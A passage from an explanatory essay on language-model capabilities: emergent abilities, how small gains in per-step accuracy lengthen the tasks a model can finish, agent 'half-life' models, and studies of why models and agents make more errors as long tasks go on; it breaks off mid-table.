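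Compute also predicts the best scores developers can reach, although not on every subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, limits estimated from earlier models fitted later ones well. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, presumably because developers improved the training that follows pretraining.

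All these forecasts come close to the advance predictions that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked for, but they begin with a test that somebody chose. Wei and colleagues also called emergence unpredictable in the sense that nobody has a full list of what a model can do. Forecasting scores on known tests doesn't help with abilities that nobody thought to test.

### Discontinuous on every reasonable scale

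Capability has no natural unit, so a researcher can make almost any curve look smoother or steeper by rescaling an axis. The best available check is to try several smooth scores and see whether the sudden change still appears.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or larger ones trained on less.

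On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and GSM8K in both languages), models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. This loss figure can't be compared with the Chinchilla figures, because loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern on MMLU and the Chinese exam when they switched to a smooth score, the probability that a model gave to the right option. Snell and colleagues report the same for MMLU and a test of common sense.

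The other smooth score that Du and colleagues tried, the *Brier score*, can mislead because it can improve without a model getting better at picking the correct answer. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The second model scores better only because it spreads its probability evenly.

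In the experiments of Du and colleagues, the Brier score improved before the threshold, but only while it was no better than 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same score to show that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in LaMDA had developed gradually. Some of that smooth improvement may have come from better-calibrated probabilities.

Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition better fits cases such as LLaMA-13B, a small Meta model that beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. It also changes what can be concluded about scale from the evidence, because developers can lower loss with better methods as well as with more compute.

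In the curves that Du and colleagues drew, scores stay flat until the loss falls to the threshold, then climb gradually rather than jump. Some of that climb may come from models learning the answer format rather than the subject being tested. MMLU requires answers in a multiple-choice format, so a model that knows plenty of history but doesn't follow the format will score as if it knew none. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the word problems aren't multiple choice and their scores start to climb at about the same loss.

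Chance also affects whether a model learns an ability. Parameters start out random, so two models of the same size trained on the same text can turn out differently. Most charts of scores against size show only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

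Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one model size, and 40%, 60% and 80% succeed at the next three. A developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes. A chart of those results would show a jump between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rose by the same 20 percentage points at each step.

This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute. It means a published jump may be partly luck, and another set of runs could have put it at a different model size. But Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a smooth score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so individual models did tend either to have the skill or to lack it.

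They also found one abrupt change. No model with fewer than three layers (the stages of a Transformer's calculation) learned to add the longer numbers, but at three layers some runs succeeded. Most runs did not succeed until the models were well above that size, so a chart showing a single run at each size would have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models behave the same way. They took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset part of its final layers at random, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up a tenth of the text, the runs again fell into two groups. One group scored close to zero because the models hadn't learned the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model learned the format in every run. This supports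 the argument about luck, but it is weak evidence about harder abilities, since most of the difference came from whether the models learned the format. Training a leading model 80 times is too expensive, so nobody knows how much of the variation between large models is luck.

### A different internal mechanism

The strongest reason to call an ability new in kind would be that the model has started to compute its output in a different way. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally, have observed this change in small models. They look mostly at *attention heads*, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. The best-known example is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If a letter has mentioned "Mrs Alvarez" and "Mrs"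 has just appeared again, an induction head makes "Alvarez" more likely.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of public models with saved versions from throughout their training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. In one task, the model had to predict the next digit in a sequence that had started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all the runs at the two largest sizes did, at apparently random points in training. Larger models learned it sooner on average.

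When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave to the right digit rose from very small to large between consecutive saved versions, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run. In the same interval, several attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly over the text. One now attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model needed to copy.

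Baherwani and colleagues then showed that the link is causal by taking the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version and imposing them on the version just before it, without changing anything else. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one did, so it already had everything else the task needed.

Scoring can't explain this, because probability is a smooth measure. In another small Transformer, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several smooth measures. But a sudden change during training differs from a sudden change with size. If larger models usually learn the pattern sooner, the proportion that learn it before training ends will rise gradually with size, even though each model learns it abruptly. Zhao and colleagues saw this gradual rise.

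Even the abrupt changes may have gradual causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers held chosen parts of a model fixed during training to find out why induction heads form so suddenly. They traced the sudden change to three smaller circuits that each developed continuously. If copying works only when all three are good enough, their gradual improvements would combine into a sharp one, as with the ten-token answer, but this sharp improvement would be a property of the model and would remain under any scoring rule.

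Other mechanisms form without any sudden change. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracks how language models represent numbers internally and finds that the structure builds up smoothly from the start of pretraining. Models trained only on modular arithmetic (the kind used for clock times) instead memorise examples for a long time, then abruptly develop a structured representation. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares two attention phenomena in models with about a billion parameters. One built up gradually and the other appeared in a sharp jump, and the amounts of training text at which they emerged differed by a factor of 10 to 20.

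A new mechanism can form gradually, and the shape of a score curve is a poor guide to whether one has formed. There is good evidence that new mechanisms do form, but it comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones and from skills about as simple as copying. Even on the better-known tests, Snell and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability that the small model already had. If the small model already had the ability, a larger model that seems to have gained a new skill may only have become able to use it without help.

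## How small gains in step accuracy lengthen tasks

The arithmetic behind the ten-token answers also works in reverse, giving the length of task that a model can finish with a chosen probability.

### The length formula

*Step accuracy*, p, is the probability that a model gets one step of a longer task right. Suppose p is the same at every step, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability p^H. To find the length at which a model succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

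H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps finished with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When step accuracy, p, is high, the 50% length is close to 0.693 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when a model is already accurate. An extra 0.01 percentage points adds less than one step at 99% accuracy, but 77 steps at 99.9%.

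Of the two shop bookkeepers, the one who makes a mistake about every fifty entries has a step accuracy of 98%, and the one who makes a mistake about every fifty thousand has a step accuracy of 99.998%. If the shop has 3,000 entries a year, the first has practically no chance of finishing the year without a mistake, while the second has a 94% chance.

### Opposite conclusions from the same formula

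In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, applied the formula to tokens. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated this conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

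The formula implies that a long enough output will fail, but how long depends on the error rate. With an error rate of 1% per token, a model has an even chance of getting through 69 tokens without an error. For an even chance at 100,000 tokens, it needs an error rate of about seven in a million, which is very low, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

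In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended much on distant context, and they think errors on these tokens decide whether a long answer is right. A 1,000-token answer is almost never right if every token carries a 1% risk of spoiling it, but it is right about 40% of the time if only 90 tokens carry that risk.

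But if important tokens are a fixed share of the text, the decay is still exponential, only slower. It stops being exponential only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they don't fit this hypothesis to data.

A better objection is that models can recover from mistakes. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant points out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text grows. Another defends a version of LeCun's worry that doesn't need the formula, arguing that a model learns to recover only from the kinds of mistakes that appear in its training text with a correct continuation. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, but scientists rarely do their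 thinking in public. This participant therefore expects models to stay grammatical over any length of text long before they can write sound scientific papers.

That worry seems more serious to me, but it concerns training data, which developers can change. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and can score higher by correcting them.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue for optimism. Progress on short tests seems to slow as scores approach 100%, but the last small gains are the ones that lengthen tasks most. For the 50% length to double in every period, starting from one step, step accuracy after t periods has to be 2^(−1/2^t):

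| Period | Step accuracy needed | Gain in percentage points | 50% length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.70% | | 8 |
| 4 | 95.76% | 4.06 | 16 |
| 5 | 97.86% | 2.10 | 32 |
| 6 | 98.92% | 1.07 | 64 |
| 7 | 99.46% | 0.54 | 128 |
| 8 | 99.73% | 0.27 | 256 |

On a test of 200 short questions, the last two models' scores would differ by about half a question on average, yet one can finish tasks twice as long as the other. Sinha and colleagues add that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task a model can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its score on short questions. Slow progress on short tests is poor evidence that task length isn't growing quickly, though none of this shows that it is.

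### Whether the growth is exponential

Sinha and colleagues call the improvement in task length "exponential" in their summary, but where they derive the formula, they say that length grows "hyperbolically", which accurately describes how it depends on step accuracy. Length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

Length grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion each year. Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 1% and a 50% length of 69 steps. If developers halve the error rate every year, the length reaches about 2,200 steps after five years. If they cut it by 0.1 percentage points a year, the length only doubles in that time, to 138 steps. If the error rate can't go below 0.1%, perhaps because one instruction in a thousand is ambiguous, the length never exceeds 693 steps.

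The formula doesn't explain why error rates would fall by a constant proportion. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a tentative explanation. Developers have increased training data roughly exponentially, so if the failure rate falls as a power law in relevant data, it will also fall exponentially over time. This explanation implies that growth in task length will slow if growth in data does.

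Whether returns diminish also depends on which quantities are plotted. For the models in the table above, step accuracy flattens out over time, while the curve for task length keeps getting steeper. If the horizontal axis shows compute instead of time, the answer depends on how fast errors fall as compute grows. If a hundred times the compute cuts the error rate tenfold, models can complete tasks ten times longer. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies task length by a constant factor, although each additional step takes more compute than the one before.

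If step errors fell only as slowly as the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for compute, doubling the task length would take about a million times the compute. Errors must have fallen much faster, because the task lengths that METR measured doubled about every seven months. But better methods may explain much of that improvement, and nobody has a reliable scaling exponent for step errors. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit one to their running-total task because they had at most four model sizes from any one family. The gains from larger models didn't seem to be shrinking, though.

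### What happens when a model repairs its errors

So far, one error has been enough to ruin a task. Suppose instead that a model catches and fixes a share r of its errors before they do any damage. The effective error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and the length formula becomes:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

If a model gets 99% of steps right (p = 0.99) and repairs 90% of its errors (r = 0.9), its effective error rate is 0.1%. With repair, its 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 690, although its step accuracy is still 99%. Raising step accuracy to 99.9% with no repair would lengthen tasks by the same amount, so nobody can tell from length alone whether a model has started making fewer errors or fixing more of them.

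A high r is hard to achieve because repair has several parts. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides it into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first error and producing a correct solution. If a repair needs all three and each works 90% of the time, r is only 73% and the 50% length is about 255 steps. A model can sometimes skip locating the error by redoing the whole solution, but redoing a year of bookkeeping to fix one refund takes a lot of work.

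Checking can also do harm. If the model in the example also wrongly changes one correct step in a thousand, the 50% length drops from about 690 steps to about 350. Sinha and colleagues saw something like this when they told models to recheck their running total on every turn. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Some of the Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and the models' accuracy later collapsed.

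Miranda suggests a model of repair in which a system that has gone off track has some chance of recovering at every later step. If it goes off track with probability 1% per step and recovers with probability 10%, its chance of being on track at the end levels off at about 91% as tasks get longer, instead of falling to zero. This model suits tasks where a late repair is as good as an early one, such as keeping a ledger that only has to be right at the end of the year, but not tasks where the system can't undo a mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier when the money can't be recovered.

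Software outside the model can also repair errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, typical of GPT-4.1 mini's shorter answers, a model working alone would have an even chance of completing just 693 moves without an error.

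Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh request to the model for every move, showing it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The software repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

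With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the system should solve the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. It completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting takes surprisingly little computation here, because the lead an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of steps covered by each vote, since long sequences of moves rarely match exactly. The researchers also supplied the plan, and each step was small enough that the right answer was the most common one.

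Errors must also be largely independent, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. To reduce such mistakes, the software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which tended to indicate confusion. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. Majority voting barely helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it on running totals, perhaps because every vote came from a model reading the same long history.

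The million-move result is still the clearest example of long-task stability improving while single-step accuracy barely changes. The improvement came from running the model more often and from the scaffold's voting method, so scale alone doesn't explain it.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into steps that anyone can count. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured length in human working time instead. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. If h is the 50% length, an agent succeeds at a task of length t with probability

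2^(−t/h)

Ord calls h the agent's *half-life*, because radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula. Setting the probability equal to q and solving for t gives the length that the agent can finish with probability q:

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

METR estimated a 50% length of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its best model at the time. For that model, the formula predicts:

| Required probability of success | Share of the 50% length | Predicted length |
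|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145, or about one seventieth | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.00144, or about one seven-hundredth | 5 seconds |

The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both. If the failure rate halves every seven months, every task length in the table doubles in the same time. Agents then reach 99% reliability at any given length about three and a half years after they first reach 50%.

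Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of a series of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Several of the model's assumptions may not hold. The failure rate may change during a task, and in some experiments models do make more mistakes as they go on. Agents may correct some of their errors. The time a task takes people may be a poor measure of its difficulty for an agent, because AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and rapidly does rote mathematics that would take people a very long time. METR scored all of its tasks automatically, so an agent's half-life on them may not apply to other work.

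Even a perfect fit would not show why agents fail. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* interprets the failure rate as the share of subtasks that an agent can't yet do. Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of failing any subtask, while another always fails the same 2% of subtasks and never fails the rest. If each task consists of 50 subtasks drawn at random, both agents complete about 36% of tasks. Their success rates fall with task length in the same way, even though the first agent is inconsistent and the second lacks particular skills.

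Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 320 minutes on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% length is about 60 minutes and its 80% length about 13 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 expected from a single half-life. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall with length because the long tasks the agent finishes are mostly the easier ones.

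*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that METR's 80% lengths are a quarter to a sixth as long as its 50% lengths. The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts about a third. Ord dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after a new analysis of METR's data. He now thinks that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on and that the 99% length is probably less than one seventieth of the 50% length. The 99% length is very uncertain because two curves that fit the data about equally well give values that differ by a factor of 20.

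The failure rate may not actually decline during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that if an agent's results follow the kind of curve that METR fits, and its 80% length is at most a quarter of its 50% length, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to run the same agent on the same task more than once and see how often the results agree.

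## Why models make more mistakes as a task goes on

A model's accuracy on each step often falls as a task goes on, even when the steps don't get any harder. The length formula leaves this out, because it uses the same accuracy for the hundredth step as for the first. The clearest evidence of the decline comes from the running-total task, which Sinha and colleagues designed to test execution separately from planning and knowledge.

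### How accuracy falls on a running total

On each turn, a model looks up one word in a dictionary and adds the word's number to a running total. The dictionary pairs 100 five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The main experiment used 100 versions of the task and seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all of which answered without intermediate reasoning.

Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, so its average accuracy over those turns can't have been much above 95%.

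Models make more mistakes as a task goes on partly because a wrong total makes every later total wrong too. But accuracy still fell over the task when Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

In both model families, larger models lasted for more turns. The dictionary already contains everything the model needs, so this advantage can't come from storing more knowledge, which is how people often explain it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may have several internal circuits for the same calculation, so that an error in one matters less, but this is only a guess.

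Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of them, stayed almost perfect over many turns. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The hard part seems to be keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

### Long text or earlier mistakes

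By turn 100, a model is reading a much longer text than on turn 1, and the text probably contains some of its own wrong answers. Either could cause the decline in accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

When every earlier answer was right, any remaining decline had to come from the length of the text. The smaller models declined, but larger ones declined less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect. Scale largely solved the problem, at least at this length.

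Accuracy on turn 100 was lower when more of the earlier answers were wrong. This is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when the text it reads includes its own earlier errors. Larger models were no less prone to it, and the results suggest they may be more prone.

Self-conditioning makes sense for a model pretrained to predict text, because a page full of bad sums is likely to continue with another bad sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt gives the model a few correct examples to imitate, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. In the shop's ledger, a refund misrecorded in March would carry a wrong balance into April and also make a new mistake in April more likely.

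The Qwen3 reasoning models did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, since it rewards models for correct results. But the software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

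Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps, without training them as reasoning models, did not stop them from making more errors after a history with planted mistakes. Removing older turns from the text helped, which is further evidence that the mistakes in the text caused the additional errors.

Sinha and colleagues then looked for the same problem in failed attempts at more realistic tasks, which other researchers had already annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because it is often unclear which step counts as a mistake, and an agent may repeat a failed action because it doesn't know a better one.

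### How many steps fit into one turn

In a second experiment, a model received many words at once and had to report only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step that would give this result |
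|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses the length formula, so it treats errors as independent and doesn't count mistakes that the model corrects before answering. The step counts come from only 20 to 50 attempts per list length, but the gap between GPT-5 and the rest is too large for the small sample to matter much.

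A long sum is also unusually easy for a long task, because a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a chain of 2-by-2 matrix multiplications, which is much harder to do in parallel. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, while those that reasoned first managed much longer chains.

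### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from similar failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave models four puzzles that become harder as pieces are added. One was the Towers of Hanoi. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

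On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but on large ones both scored close to zero. Reasoning models also began to write less reasoning near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the complete algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

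Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the tests. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, and models scored zero for failing to solve them. On the Towers of Hanoi, one model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, but there were too few trials for a firm result.

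The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version of their paper. But they pointed out that models had already begun to fail on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

Output length is a weaker explanation. Lawsen estimates that the models had room to write out solutions for up to about 12 disks, yet most failed before nine. Lawsen replies that they stopped early, before running out of room, but that would leave a correct, unfinished list. Instead, with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

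Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation of the Hanoi results. The models knew the right plan, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake in carrying it out. This also explains why supplying the algorithm made no difference. A steady error rate of 1% per move would by itself produce something like a collapse, with success rates of 28% at seven disks, 8% at eight and less than 1% at nine.

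The fit isn't perfect, because the same error rate would give a 73% success rate with five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. The error rate probably rose with puzzle size. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

To test whether the random choice of tokens caused the errors, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It still collapsed, and slightly sooner. This rules out random choice as the cause, but not errors of execution, because the move a model rates most probable can still be wrong.

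In River Crossing, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves, too early to blame the length of the task. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so models had little chance to learn them. The collapse to zero therefore seems to have had at least two causes: faulty planning in River Crossing and faulty execution in the other puzzle.

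### What happens on longer agent tasks

Agents also succeed less often on longer tasks, though it is harder to say why. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, tried each task three times with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 attempts.

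With the plainer scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. But the time a task takes a person did not reliably predict its difficulty for the agents. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a comparable programming task needs 15 to 25. The agents' scores seem to have tracked the number of steps more closely than the time a person would need.

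Khanal and colleagues say that model rankings differ substantially between short and long tasks. Some of their results support this. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both solved about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Qwen3 30B solved 34% of the longest and Llama 3.3 70B solved 55%. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks but only fourth highest on the longest.

But the same four models lead both rankings, and the correlation between the two is about 0.8. GLM's lead on short tasks was only one percentage point, well within the margin of error. A short test is a fair way to identify the top group of models but a poor way to rank them within it.

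In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks into one. Their test, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

On website tasks, success collapsed after very few subtasks were added. On database and operating system tasks, it held up for longer, then dropped sharply. A constant chance of failure per subtask would cause the biggest drop at the start, so a late, sharp drop suggests that each subtask became more likely to fail as the task grew. But the added subtasks could also have been harder.

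Wang and colleagues also used a language model to label why attempts failed, using seven categories that can overlap. On 40 attempts, the model's labels agreed well with one human expert's, and better than two experts' labels agreed with each other. The seven categories and the other studies' findings can be grouped into four kinds of failure: lost context, spreading errors, poor planning and early stopping.

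### Lost context

An agent can lose information when its text grows too long and the software cuts the beginning. It can also fail to use information that is still there. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a shopping agent sets a filter for new products, browses for a long time and then puts a refurbished one in the cart, although the instruction to buy new is still in its text.

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) mainly study the second problem in *Staying on Task*. They gave models long lists of small, separate jobs, such as solving a sum, sorting a few identifiers or replacing codes with words, and the models had to write out every result. An error in one line didn't change the right answer to the next, so the test is more like sorting a thousand invoices than keeping a ledger.

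Seven open-weight models each processed 1,440 lists. As the combined length of input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by 63%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the seven, fell from 91% to 55%. At the longest length, it completed 41 of 240 lists without error, and four of the seven models completed none without error.

The models often lost their place while still applying the right operation. When sorting lists of identifiers, they frequently produced properly sorted lines made of the wrong identifiers. Without line numbers, accuracy at the longest length was about 65% lower on the sorting and code-replacement tasks, but only 16% lower on arithmetic. Part of this drop came from the scoring, because skipping one unnumbered line shifted every later line out of position and made them all count as wrong.

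The type of operation also affected accuracy. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash was still 96% accurate on arithmetic but only 26% accurate at rearranging tables, so a model that uses a long text well for one operation may not do so for another.

### Spreading errors

In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent builds a database table but forgets to leave out deleted records. Every later report that uses the table has inflated figures, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Through self-conditioning, an error also makes new errors more likely, even in later steps that don't depend on it.

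Khanal and colleagues argue that errors cluster in this way, citing success rates that fell faster than a constant failure rate would predict. They count a task of 30 to 120 minutes as about four short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of short tasks, so at a constant failure rate it would have solved 33% of these longer ones, but it solved 22%.

However, the factor of four is hard to justify when the short tasks take at most five minutes. The prediction is also too low, rather than too high, for three of the four best models. For example, DeepSeek V3 was predicted to solve 74% but solved 85%.

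Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", when an agent stops making coherent progress, by measuring how varied its tool calls were over five consecutive calls. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its attempts at the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while most weaker models never did. They suggest that better models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them.

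The result may have a more ordinary explanation, because their threshold seems to measure variety in tool use more than breakdown. It works out to at least four different tools in five calls, which an agent could easily use in normal work. It would also miss an agent that kept repeating the same failed call.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem that it calls *in-context locking*. Agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one game, the agent moved around a grid of letters and had to work out how each letter affected its score or energy. Agents often settled on an early guess and kept exploring in ways that could not correct it. Even a correct guess can do harm, because an agent that has found one working strategy may never look for a better one.

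### Poor planning

Some agents fail because they choose the wrong steps or put them in the wrong order, such as stacking blocks before clearing a space for them. Wang and colleagues found that planning errors were among the most damaging failures, because they tend to come early and affect everything that follows. They classed 72.5% of the failures they labelled as problems that arise while an agent works. This group includes planning errors, but also misread instructions, missed changes in the environment and accumulated errors, so the figure doesn't show how often planning alone caused a failure.

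They conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix the main causes of failure. Their main comparison, between GPT-5-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet, is poor evidence for that because it doesn't vary model size while holding everything else fixed. Sinha and colleagues did vary size within two families, and found that larger models stayed accurate for longer even when the task required no planning.

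Luo and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty by changing the number of hidden rules in the grid game. GLM-4.5 could explore for as long as it liked. Its score, as a percentage of the maximum, fell steadily:

| Hidden rules | Score, % of maximum | Equivalent number of rules found |
|---|---|---|
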